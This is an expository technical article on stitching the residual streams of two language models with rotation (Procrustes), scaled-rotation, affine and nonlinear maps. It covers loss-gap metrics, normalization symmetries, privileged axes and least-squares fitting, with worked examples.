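# Rotation, affine and nonlinear maps for stitching the residual streams of language models

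## Joining two language models at the residual stream

Model stitching builds one neural network out of parts of two. In language models, the first layers of a source model process a text, a learned function called the map translates the resulting internal state for a target model, and the target model's later layers predict the next word. Training adjusts only the map. Researchers mostly use stitching to measure how similarly two models represent information. If a very simple map, such as a rotation, makes the stitched model predict well, the two models probably keep similar information in a similar arrangement. If only a more flexible map works, such as a small neural network, the evidence for that conclusion is weaker. A stitching result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of map produced it.

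### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the path of a single token. The model first looks up a vector for it, the embedding, with $d$ coordinates. This $d$ is the width of the model: 512 in the original transformer, several thousand in many later ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, a small network that works on each token alone. Both parts take a normalized copy of the vector as input, and both add their output back onto the vector itself. Writing $h_\ell$ for the vector after layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ for everything the layer computes,

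$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $f_\ell$ also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens, which the formula leaves out.

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no computing of its own. A layer passes information on by adding it to the stream, and any later layer can read it by multiplying the stream by a weight matrix. After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each exponential by their sum to give a probability for every possible next token.

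The individual coordinates are largely arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave as before. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, writes out the cancellation. If the hidden state $h$ (a row vector) becomes $hQ$, with $Q$ a rotation matrix, and the matrix $W$ that reads it becomes $Q^\top W$, then

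$$(hQ)(Q^\top W) = hW,$$

because $QQ^\top$ is the identity. Multiplying $h$ by a constant and dividing $W$ by the same constant cancels too. In a real transformer this holds only approximately, on Han's account, since the normalization step usually multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain and a rotation mixes the coordinates up. (One can fold those gains into the next weight matrix, a step that Elhage and colleagues describe, and that removes much of the trouble.)

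Two models may have learned the same thing but store it in unrelated coordinates. Han rotated hidden states from the middle of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and the summed squared distance between the originals and the rotated copies reached about 700,000. A version of the model with suitably rotated weights would compute the same function from those copies. Feeding one model's hidden states directly into another is therefore unlikely to work, and joining them requires a map.

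### One pass through a stitched model

*NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) joins two models of the same shape, which makes it an easy example to follow. Tulu-Pythia-6.9b is a transformer. RWKV-4-Raven-7B is a recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size memory along the text instead of using attention, but it also has a residual stream. Both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. In one combination, Pythia supplies the first 5 layers and RWKV the remaining 27.

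1. The tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Pythia embeds them and runs its first 5 layers, which leaves one hidden state per token.
2. The map turns each hidden state into a vector of the target's width. It treats every token separately and in the same way, so it cannot move information between tokens.
3. RWKV's layers 6 to 32 run on the mapped vectors. RWKV's own embedding and first 5 layers play no part.
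4. RWKV's unembedding and softmax produce the next-token probabilities, and comparing these with the tokens that actually came next gives the loss.

The stitched model $B_{>m} \circ T \circ A_{\le \ell}$ runs the source model $A$ through layer $\ell$, applies the map $T$, and then runs everything in the target model $B$ above layer $m$.

All of this assumes that both models receive the same tokens. If their tokenizers split the text differently, the fifth hidden state in the source may cover a different stretch of text from the fifth in the target, so there is no obvious way to pair vectors for fitting the map. Kotama and colleagues chose two models with a shared tokenizer to avoid this, and Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitch only within model families that share a tokenizer. Which source layer is joined to which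 target layer also affects the result, sometimes in odd ways. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, got high accuracy from small image networks by joining a late layer of one to a much earlier layer of the other.

There are two common ways to fit the map. Activation matching runs both models on the same text and adjusts the map to minimize the squared error between its output and the target model's hidden states. Task-loss training runs the whole stitched model and adjusts the map to improve next-token predictions. Chen and colleagues use activation matching because task-loss training sends gradients back through all the later layers, which takes much more compute.

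Minimizing the error at the join isn't guaranteed to minimize the stitched model's loss. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on transformer architecture, explains the reason: layers add to the stream, but they compute what they add nonlinearly. Every later layer changes its contribution in response to an error $v$ at the join, so the error at the top is generally different from $v$. A small error in a direction to which the later layers are sensitive may increase the loss more than a large error in another direction.

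*Represented but misread* (2026) stitches the base version of a model to its fine-tuned version. Joining them at the very bottom or the very top should reproduce one of the two parent models, and it did. This check on the code takes almost no effort.

### History

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers for image recognition. They joined the lower layers of one convolutional network to the upper layers of another, AlexNet, with a learned linear layer in between, and called the results "Franken-CNNs". Without the learned layer, the hybrids misclassified more than 99% of images. With it, and with a lower network also trained on ImageNet, the error was 43% when the join came after the first convolutional layer, the same as AlexNet's own, and 50% when it came after the fifth. They also trained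 maps to undo the effect of a vertical image flip in the network's hidden activations. At the deeper layers, the maps with smaller squared error gave worse classifications. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, returned to stitching as a general way to compare networks. They defined a "stitching penalty", the loss of the stitched model under the best map from a chosen family minus the loss of the original model. The choice of family determines which differences between networks affect the penalty. For example, if the family contains all rotations, rotating the source network's hidden states doesn't change the penalty.

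### Loss, loss gap and share recovered

The next-token loss of a model on a text of $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came $i$-th. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. A model that gives the right token a probability of 5% every time has a loss of 3.0 nats. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is $e^L$. In this case it is 20, meaning that the model does as well as one that spreads its bets evenly over 20 tokens, the right one among them. Going the other way, the stitched versions of Apertus, a 32-layer language model, in *Represented but misread*, have perplexities of 6.0 to 6.7, or 1.79 to 1.90 nats.

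The loss gap of a map $T$ is the stitched model's loss minus that of the unmodified target model:

$$G(T) = L(B_{>m} \circ T \circ A_{\le \ell}) - L(B).$$

The gap $G$ is the stitching penalty of Bansal and colleagues, computed with next-token loss and one particular map instead of the best one. The stitched model's perplexity is $e^{G}$ times the target's, so a gap of 0.1 nats raises perplexity by about 11%, regardless of the target's own loss.

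Part of the gap in loss between a stitched model and the model that supplies its later layers can come from the early layers rather than the map. When Chen and colleagues used an affine map to join the early layers of GPT-2 small to the later layers of GPT-2 medium, the stitched model had a loss of 3.08 nats, 0.31 higher than the 2.77 of GPT-2 medium alone. GPT-2 small alone has a loss of 3.07, so the stitched model is about as good as its source. The early layers of a weaker model may lack information that the stronger model would have computed by that point, in which case a map applied to one token at a time can't be expected to supply all of it.

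To compare two maps at the same join, the natural figure is the share of the gap recovered when map $T_2$ replaces map $T_1$:

$$\frac{G(T_1) - G(T_2)}{G(T_1)}.$$

In a hypothetical example, the target model has a loss of 3.0 nats, and the stitched model has a loss of 3.8 nats with a rotation and 3.2 nats with an affine map. The affine map reduces the rotation's gap from 0.8 to 0.2 nats, recovering 75% of it. This percentage is negative if the second map does worse than the first, and it can exceed 100% if the stitched model beats the target, which is possible when the source model is the stronger one. The percentage should be reported with the gap in nats, because recovering half of a 0.02-nat gap is only a small improvement.

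A percentage of the raw loss is a poor substitute, because raw loss includes the unpredictability of the text itself, which no map could remove, and it changes with the target model. In the invented example the raw loss falls by only 16%, although the second map removes three quarters of the damage. Chen and colleagues report their results as such percentages. Going from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million one raises the loss by 27% over the target's own, and going from Gemma-2-2b to Gemma-2-9b (Google's open models) raises it by 39%. By this measure the second join looks nearly one and a half times as bad, but the gaps in nats are close, at 0.85 and 0.92. Most of the difference in percentages comes from the larger Gemma model's lower loss (2.36 nats, against 3.14 for the larger Pythia). Even nats aren't perfectly comparable here, because the two families split text into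 different tokens and the loss is an average per token, but this doesn't affect comparisons between two maps at the same join.

### The kinds of map and the question they raise

Four kinds of map matter for language models, written here for a source and a target of equal width:

- A rotation, $h \mapsto hQ$, keeps all distances and angles (reflections count as rotations), and the best one in squared error has an exact formula, the Procrustes solution.
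- A rotation with a uniform scale, $h \mapsto c\,hQ$, also stretches or shrinks everything by one common factor.
- An affine map, $h \mapsto hP + b$, allows any matrix $P$ and a constant shift $b$, so it can stretch some directions and flatten others.
- A nonlinear map, or connector, is a small neural network, and its translation can bend, treating one region of the space differently from another.

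Each family contains, or nearly contains, the one before it. An affine map with $P = cQ$ and $b = 0$ is a scaled rotation, and a neural network can copy any affine map if it has a linear path around its nonlinear part. The best map in a larger family therefore never does worse on the data and objective used to fit it. A more constrained map can still do better on new text, or on next-token loss after a fit by squared error, and it has fewer parameters to estimate. At a width of 4,096, a rotation has about 8.4 million free parameters and an affine map has about 16.8 million.

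How much more of the loss gap does each more flexible map recover, and what does it show about two models if they need one? An intuitive reading, which may be wrong, is that a rotation suffices when the two models' hidden states have nearly the same shape, an affine map is needed when some directions are stretched, and a nonlinear map is needed when the relation between the two spaces is curved.

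That reading assumes that the map only translates. Bansal and colleagues worried that a powerful enough map could learn to do part of the task itself, so they tested this by stitching an untrained, random network to a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so their linear maps were not performing the early layers' computation. Hernandez and colleagues are more suspicious, and suggest that a map may succeed without reproducing the hidden states that the later layers normally receive, by finding some other input that leads to similar outputs. If they're right, a small loss gap under a flexible map is fairly weak evidence that two models share a geometry, and success with a rotation, which allows the fewest such workarounds, is stronger evidence.

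## Rotation-only maps and the Procrustes solution

Finding the rotation that best maps one model's hidden states onto another's, in squared error, takes one matrix decomposition and no gradient training.

To set up the problem, run both models on the same text and collect the hidden states of $n$ tokens. The source's hidden states become the rows of a matrix $X$, and the target's hidden states for the same tokens, in the same order, become the rows of $Y$. For models of equal width, both matrices are $n \times d$. The task is to find the $d \times d$ matrix $W$ that minimizes

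$$\|XW - Y\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W^\top W = I.$$

The squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds up the squares of all entries, so the objective is the total squared distance between the mapped states and their targets. The constraint makes $W$ a rotation, counting reflections as rotations, so $W$ cannot stretch the states. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025), a method for compressing language models, uses "rotation" in the same loose sense. Statisticians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem, named after the bandit in Greek myth who stretched his victims or cut off their limbs to make them fit his bed. Peter Schönemann solved it in a 1964 thesis and published the solution in 1966.

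### Schönemann's solution

Expanding the square gives

$$\|XW - Y\|_F^2 = \|XW\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(W^\top X^\top Y),$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Rotating the rows of $X$ doesn't change their lengths, so $\|XW\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2$, and only the last term depends on $W$. The error is therefore smallest when $\mathrm{tr}(W^\top M)$ is largest, with $M = X^\top Y$. This $M$ is a $d \times d$ table. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ multiplies source coordinate $i$ by target coordinate $j$ and adds up the products over all tokens.

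The singular value decomposition writes any such matrix as $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal, with entries $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d \ge 0$. Moving a factor from the end of a product to the front doesn't change the trace, so

$$\mathrm{tr}(W^\top U\Sigma V^\top) = \mathrm{tr}(V^\top W^\top U\,\Sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} z_{ii}\,\sigma_i, \qquad Z = V^\top W^\top U.$$

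As a product of orthogonal matrices, $Z$ is orthogonal too. Its columns have length 1, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is at most $\sum_i \sigma_i$. It reaches this limit when $Z$ is the identity. Solving $V^\top W^\top U = I$ for $W$ gives

$$W = UV^\top,$$

and putting this back into the expanded square gives the minimum error,

$$\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i.$$

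If the source is a rotated copy of the target, as in Han's experiment, the singular values sum to $\|X\|_F^2$, which equals $\|Y\|_F^2$. The error is then zero, and $W$ undoes the rotation. If no source coordinate is correlated with any target coordinate, the singular values are all close to zero and the error is close to $\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2$.

The solution is unique only if every singular value of $M$ is positive. This requires more tokens than coordinates, because otherwise some singular values are exactly zero and the data don't determine how $W$ should treat the corresponding directions. At a width of 4,096, a few pages of text supply enough tokens for a unique solution, though a good one requires many more.

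Hidden states often lie far from the origin in a similar direction. *Rotate2Think* (Sharma, Pal and Zouaq, 2026) took several models and, for each one, averaged the last-layer hidden states over each prompt and separately over the reasoning text the model wrote in response. Within each set, the cosine between a vector and the set's mean was about 0.93 on average, so nearly all the vectors pointed in roughly the same direction. The cosine between the two sets' means was only about 0.66. Without correction for the means, $X^\top Y$ is largely the outer product of the two mean vectors, so the fit mostly aligns those.

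The remedy is to allow a constant shift $b$ as well as the rotation. For any fixed $W$, the best shift is $b = \mu_Y - \mu_X W$, where $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ are the mean rows of $X$ and $Y$. Substituting it back leaves the original problem with the means subtracted from both sides. One therefore centres both matrices, computes $UV^\top$ from the centred versions, and maps a new hidden state by

$$h \mapsto (h - \mu_X)W + \mu_Y.$$

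Sharma, Pal and Zouaq use this formula. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses the same fit within a single model to rotate its hidden states for statements in other languages onto those for the English versions. Centring also makes the comparison with affine maps fairer, because an affine map includes a constant shift, and a rotation without one could do worse merely because the two models' averages differ.

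A plain rotation can do surprisingly badly if the two models work at different scales. Suppose that the source states are exactly the target states multiplied by 3. The two sets have the same shape, but the formula gives an error of $9 + 1 - 6 = 4$ times $\|Y\|_F^2$, which is four times worse than ignoring the source and always predicting the target's mean. A uniform scale $c$ fixes this. The best rotation is still $UV^\top$, and minimizing over $c$ gives

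$$c = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i}{\|X\|_F^2}, \qquad \text{with error} \quad \|Y\|_F^2 - \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i\right)^2}{\|X\|_F^2}.$$

With the scale included, the error on the fitting data can't exceed $\|Y\|_F^2$.

### A worked example with two coordinates

Let the source have two independent coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target be $(2x_1,\ 0.5x_2)$. The target contains the same information, with one direction stretched and the other squeezed. Averaged per token, the source has a total variance of 2 and the target has $4 + 0.25 = 4.25$. The matrix $M$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.5, which are also its singular values.

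| Map | Best version | Squared error left, out of 4.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | $(x_1,\ x_2)$ | $2 + 4.25 - 2 \times 2.5 = 1.25$ |
| Rotation with uniform scale | $(1.25x_1,\ 1.25x_2)$ | $4.25 - 2.5^2/2 = 1.125$ |
| Affine | $(2x_1,\ 0.5x_2)$ | 0 |

The best rotation is the identity, which leaves 29% of the target's variance unexplained. Adding a uniform scale reduces this only to 26%, because one direction should be scaled by 2 and another by 0.5, but both get the same factor. Rotating the target by any angle would change the best $W$ but none of the errors, since the singular values would stay the same.

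Scaling the rotation lowers the total error by fitting the large coordinate better, but it fits the small second coordinate worse. That coordinate's error is $(1 - 0.5)^2 = 0.25$ under the plain rotation, equal to its whole variance, and $(1.25 - 0.5)^2 \approx 0.56$ under the scaled rotation, more than twice its variance. If the target's later layers rely heavily on the small coordinate, the map with the lower squared error could easily give the higher next-token loss.

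### What a rotation keeps

For any two source vectors $u$ and $v$, written as rows,

$$(uW)(vW)^\top = uWW^\top v^\top = uv^\top,$$

so a rotation preserves every inner product. Lengths, distances and angles are all functions of inner products, so it preserves those as well. (With centring, this holds for lengths and angles measured from the mean.) The converse is also true. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, use the fact that if two sets of centred vectors have the same table of inner products up to a common factor, then a rotation and a uniform scale carry one set onto the other. A Procrustes error of zero therefore means that the two sets of hidden states are isometric. A small error means that they're approximately isometric, mainly in the directions with the most variance.

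Two models' vectors can also be compared without fitting a map. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) describes relative representations, which replace each vector with its angles to a fixed set of reference examples shown to both models. Rotating a model's space doesn't change these angles, so they are directly comparable across models.

A $d \times d$ matrix has $d^2$ entries. The constraint $W^\top W = I$ imposes $d(d+1)/2$ independent conditions, since both sides are symmetric, which leaves $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters. That is a single angle in two dimensions and 130,816 parameters at a width of 512. Allowing reflections doesn't change the count. Ruling them out would mean reversing one direction of the solution whenever $UV^\top$ contains a reflection. Reversing the direction with the smallest singular value increases the error least, by $4\sigma_d$. With thousands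 of coordinates $\sigma_d$ is usually tiny, so there's little reason to exclude reflections.

When the two models have different widths, $W$ is rectangular and the direction of the map matters. If the map goes from the narrower model to the wider one, say from 2,048 coordinates to 4,096, $W$ can satisfy $WW^\top = I$ and preserve all distances. The mapped source states then occupy a flat 2,048-dimensional slice of the target space, and the derivation works as before. The map can't reproduce target variance outside that slice. An affine map has the same limit, because its output from 2,048 coordinates also fills at most 2,048 dimensions. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses such rectangular matrices to widen a transformer without changing the function it computes.

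No linear map from 4,096 coordinates to 2,048 can keep all distances. The nearest equivalent satisfies $W^\top W = I$, so it drops half of the directions and rotates the rest. Two source states that differ only in a dropped direction end up at the same point. The matrix $UV^\top$ still maximizes the overlap term, but it may not minimize the squared error, because $\|XW\|_F^2$ now depends on which directions $W$ drops. In general, the exact minimum has no closed-form solution. Murphy and Brostow use $UV^\top$ for pairs of any widths anyway, and describe it as a projection onto a shared subspace followed by a rotation.

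### Earlier use in word translation

The method came to language processing through efforts to match word embeddings, tables with one fixed vector per word, across languages. Diallo and Fürnkranz (2022), in *Unsupervised Alignment of Distributional Word Embeddings*, credit Mikolov and colleagues with observing in 2013 that the embeddings of different languages have similar structure, even for languages as distant as English and Vietnamese. Mikolov and colleagues used least squares to fit an unconstrained linear map to word pairs from a bilingual dictionary. In 2015 Xing and colleagues scaled all word vectors to length 1 and restricted the map to a rotation, which preserves that length. In 2018 Conneau, Lample and colleagues learned the alignment from the two sets of vectors alone. Stitching language models is easier in one respect, because running both models on the same text produces any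 number of paired vectors without a dictionary.

### The symmetry argument for rotations

Some coordinate changes leave a model's behaviour unchanged. Two trained models that had learned exactly the same thing could still differ by any of these changes, so a stitching map should be able to reverse all of them. This is a better basis for choosing a map than the convenience of computing a rotation, which is no reason to expect two models to differ by one.

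Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) begin *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* by observing that layers read and write the stream only through matrices, so one could apparently multiply it by any invertible matrix and correct the weights to match. This would allow a much larger class of maps than the rotations. If nothing else in the model restricted the choice of matrix, unconstrained linear maps would be the natural class for stitching.

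Normalization narrows it down. Most recent open models normalize the hidden state before each layer reads it with RMSNorm (root-mean-square normalization),

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}.$$

Since a rotation $Q$ doesn't change $\|h\|$, rotating and then normalizing gives the same result as normalizing and then rotating. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models at low numerical precision, relies on this. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) gives the weight changes that compensate for the rotation, for every matrix in a transformer. All layers must use the same rotation, because each layer adds its output to the stream, and adding vectors from different coordinate systems would be meaningless. There are infinitely many rotations, so every such model belongs to a continuous family of weight settings that all compute the same function. *Transformer models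 are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) compares this redundancy to the gauge symmetries of particle physics.

A general matrix changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, and no correction to the weights can repair this. The stretch from the worked example, $(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (2x_1, 0.5x_2)$, shows why. Normalization sends both $(1,0)$ and its stretched version $(2,0)$ to $(1.41, 0)$, and the same happens on the second axis, so the next matrix has nothing to correct along the axes. But $(1,1)$ normalizes to itself, while its stretched version $(2, 0.5)$ normalizes to about $(1.37, 0.34)$. The next matrix would have to map $(1.37, 0.34)$ back to $(1,1)$ while leaving vectors on both axes unchanged, which no matrix can do. Murphy and Brostow state that, in general, the layer that reads an RMSNorm output can absorb a change of coordinates only if that change is a rotation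 times a uniform scale.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested the symmetry on a trained model with 200 million parameters. They gave it a version of RMSNorm with a single learned scale, multiplied all its matrices by a random rotation or its inverse, and measured the loss again. The original loss was about 3.02 nats. The rotations tended to raise the loss, but by far less than the difference in loss between two training runs with different random seeds.

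The uniform scale must be chosen more carefully in stitching than in the symmetry argument. A model can absorb a change of scale only if all its writing matrices change by the same factor, and in a stitched model the target's weights are frozen. If the map produces hidden states at half the usual length, everything the later layers add is twice as large relative to those states as it would normally be. The least-squares scale tends to make the mapped states too short. In the worked example, they have a total variance of 3.125, compared with the target's 4.25.

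I think the symmetry argument shows that a stitching map should be able to perform any rotation, since otherwise arbitrary differences in coordinates would count as real differences between models. It doesn't show that a rotation is enough, because two separately trained models also compute different functions, and the argument doesn't cover how those functions differ. Murphy and Brostow make the same point about their own result, and note that earlier theory identifies the representations of models trained by cross-entropy only up to an invertible linear map, which may stretch them. They also replaced LayerNorm in a small vision transformer with Dynamic Tanh, which squashes each coordinate separately and doesn't equalize lengths. Rotations between models did no worse relative to unconstrained linear maps than they had with LayerNorm, so normalization can't be what makes two models' geometries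 similar. They conjecture that models recover the same relations among concepts because they learn from the same world.

### LayerNorm and learned gains

Older models, including GPT-2, use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates before dividing by its length. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this is a problem because the subtraction singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, and a general rotation moves that direction. Multiplying by $I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, also removes the average, and one can fix the problem by building this multiplication into the matrices that write to the stream, so that the average is subtracted earlier. The result is an RMSNorm model that computes the same function and has the full rotational symmetry.

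No layer of a LayerNorm model uses the average of a hidden state's coordinates, so an error in that average increases the squared error at the join but doesn't affect the next-token loss. It therefore makes sense to subtract this average from each hidden state in both models before computing $W$.

Even without the repair, rotation may do little damage. Gong and colleagues rotated a randomly initialized transformer of about a million parameters and measured the largest change in its next-token probabilities. The change was very small with LayerNorm in place of RMSNorm, and considerably larger when each matrix had its own random rotation. An untrained model is a lenient test, though, because its normalization gains normally all equal 1.

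In theory, the gains reduce the symmetry much further. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains are left in place and differ between coordinates, an RMSNorm model can absorb only rotations that reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. A LayerNorm model can absorb only reorderings and a flip of all signs at once. In his numerical checks, permitted changes moved the output scores of seven models by about 0.0001 at most. Flipping the signs of separate coordinates in GPT-2, which isn't permitted because GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, moved its scores by more than 100.

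This restriction matters little for stitching, because folding the gains into the next weight matrix removes it without changing the hidden states that the map translates.

### Privileged axes and very large coordinates

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If rotations made no difference to a model, no coordinates should stand out like this. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah followed up his finding in their own model, which had a width of 1,280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point. They also measured kurtosis, a statistic for how often extreme values occur, which should be 3 if features point in random directions. It was far higher than 3 in the original hidden states but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the extreme values were specific to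 the coordinate axes. Axes that are special in this way are called a privileged basis.

They then looked for the cause of the outliers. LayerNorm wasn't responsible, because a model trained with their modified RMSNorm had outliers at least as heavy. Rounding errors also seemed unlikely, because models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers reached the same loss as the normal model, even though no large values appeared in the stream itself. That left Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, which they only provisionally identified as the cause.

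Adam adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, using the squares of past gradients. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, explains why this favours the coordinate axes. The order in which a gradient is rotated and its entries are squared affects the result, unless the rotation only reorders coordinates and flips signs. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't favour any particular axes. Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function, with the query and key matrices of one rotated inside each attention head. The two models stayed equivalent under gradient descent but separated at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. This is direct evidence only about attention heads, but the mechanism should also apply to the residual stream.

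Two studies from 2024 seem to conflict with the finding that rotations during training do no harm. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) trained a GPT-2 with 125 million parameters under a random rotation and got significantly worse results. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found the same kind of damage in transformers but hardly any in ResNet-50, an image network. The findings probably differ because the GPT-2 experiment mixed together parameters from across the model. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah rotated only the vectors passing between the stream and the layers, and Adam still worked in each layer's own coordinates.

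None of this breaks the symmetry that matters for stitching. The optimizer influences which of a family of equivalent models training produces, but they all compute the same function, and a rotation can align one model's privileged axes with another's. Privileged axes may even make general rotations unnecessary, since reordering coordinates and flipping signs might be enough.

Sweeney's results on real models are evidence against this for separately trained pairs. Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and between two versions of TinyLlama, the best such map predicted hidden states on new text worse than a constant guess. Only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had a stable partner. In models fine-tuned from the same base, coordinates largely stay in place, so leaving them unchanged is a strong default. A rotation fitted between a base model and its fine-tuned version should therefore be close to the identity,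 and its success is little evidence about whether separately trained models share a geometry.

Very large coordinates are a bigger problem for the fit than for the theory. If one coordinate out of 1,280 has 20 times the standard deviation of the others, it contributes 400 times as much to the squared error as an ordinary coordinate, and about a quarter of the total. Centring removes an outlier that is large but constant, but not one that varies from token to token. A rotation can align the source's outlier direction with the target's, but it can't change the scale. If the standard deviation is 20 in the source and 15 in the target, the mismatch leaves an average squared error of 25 per token, equal to the total variance of 25 ordinary coordinates. The Procrustes error may therefore be high even though most directions match well, or low because the outliers match and little else does.

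How often this matters is an empirical question. Murphy and Brostow tested it on vectors that represent words by their effect on a model's output. Removing the ten largest outlier directions before fitting made their rotation slightly worse, whereas whitening, which equalizes the variance of all directions before the rotation, closed most of the gap to an unconstrained linear map. In their data, at least, the limitation was unequal stretching across many directions, as in the two-coordinate example. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted rotations between the residual streams of models trained separately on different languages and found a different kind of leftover error, spread over many directions, mostly outside the target's main ones. Neither an affine map nor a small neural network matched sentences better than the rotation did.

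## Unconstrained affine maps fitted by least squares

An affine map, $h \mapsto hP + b$, can stretch directions unequally, which a rotation can't. This extra freedom doesn't always matter much. When Murphy and Brostow transferred word vectors from one language model to another and used them to steer its output towards those words, rotations achieved 92% of the effect of an unconstrained linear map. Least squares finds the best affine map in one step, without gradient training. The fitted map is harder to interpret than a rotation because least squares also flattens directions for a reason unrelated to the shape of either space.

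### The least-squares solution

With paired hidden states in the rows of $X$ and $Y$, as before, the task is to minimize

$$\|XP + \mathbf{1}b - Y\|_F^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones, so that every token receives the same shift. As with rotations, centring both matrices takes care of the shift, $b = \mu_Y - \mu_X P$, so from here on $X$ and $Y$ have mean zero. Setting the derivative with respect to $P$ to zero gives

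$$X^\top (XP - Y) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top Y.$$

The first equation means that the remaining errors are uncorrelated with every source coordinate. Otherwise, a further linear correction could reduce the error. The Procrustes rotation comes from the same matrix $M = X^\top Y$ but discards its singular values, while least squares keeps them and divides out the source covariance.

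Each column of $P$ predicts one target coordinate independently of the others, so the fit amounts to $d$ separate regressions with $d$ unknowns each. The inverse exists only if there are more tokens than coordinates. Even then, a source direction with very little variance causes trouble, because the inverse divides by that variance and turns small chance correlations into large entries of $P$. Ridge regression guards against this by adding $\lambda\|P\|_F^2$ to the error, which changes the solution to

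$$P_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y.$$

If the source's squared values along one of its principal axes add up to $v$, ridge multiplies the least-squares map on that axis by $v/(v+\lambda)$. This hardly changes the map on axes where $v$ is far above $\lambda$, and shrinks it almost to zero where $v$ is far below. With a very heavy penalty, the map is approximately $M/\lambda$, which has the same singular vectors as the Procrustes solution but isn't a rotation, because it keeps the unequal singular values.

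Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted ridge maps in both directions between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used one hidden state from each of 12,800 encyclopedia texts and chose $\lambda$ on 3,200 more. Because the hidden states have several thousand dimensions, this gave only a few texts per unknown. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the target's variance on held-out encyclopedia texts, but only 13% to 47% on the question-and-answer pairs and customer reviews under study. An affine map can therefore be quite specific to the text used to fit it, and a low score on new material may come from a poor fit rather than a difference between the models.

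### Singular values and distance from a rotation

Applying the singular value decomposition to $P$ gives

$$P = Q_1 S Q_2^\top,$$

with $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ rotations and $S$ diagonal, with entries $s_1 \ge \dots \ge s_d \ge 0$. An affine map therefore rotates the hidden state, multiplies each coordinate by its own $s_i$, rotates again and adds $b$. If every $s_i$ equals 1, the stretching step does nothing and $P$ is a rotation. If they all equal some other number, $P$ is a rotation with a uniform scale. A zero means that the map deletes a direction.

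The spread of the singular values thus measures how far $P$ is from a rotation. The squared distance from $P$ to the nearest rotation, and to the nearest rotation with a uniform scale, is

$$\min_Q \|P - Q\|_F^2 = \sum_i (s_i - 1)^2, \qquad \min_{c,\,Q} \|P - cQ\|_F^2 = \sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2,$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the mean singular value. For the earlier map $(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (2x_1, 0.5x_2)$ these distances are 1.25 and 1.125, the same as the squared errors of the two constrained maps in that example. They agree because both source coordinates had variance 1. In real hidden states the variances differ enormously, and a large $s_i$ in a direction that the source hardly uses adds a lot to the distance but affects few predictions. The ratio $s_1/s_d$, another common summary, is worse in this respect, since the smallest singular values depend heavily on sampling error and on $\lambda$.

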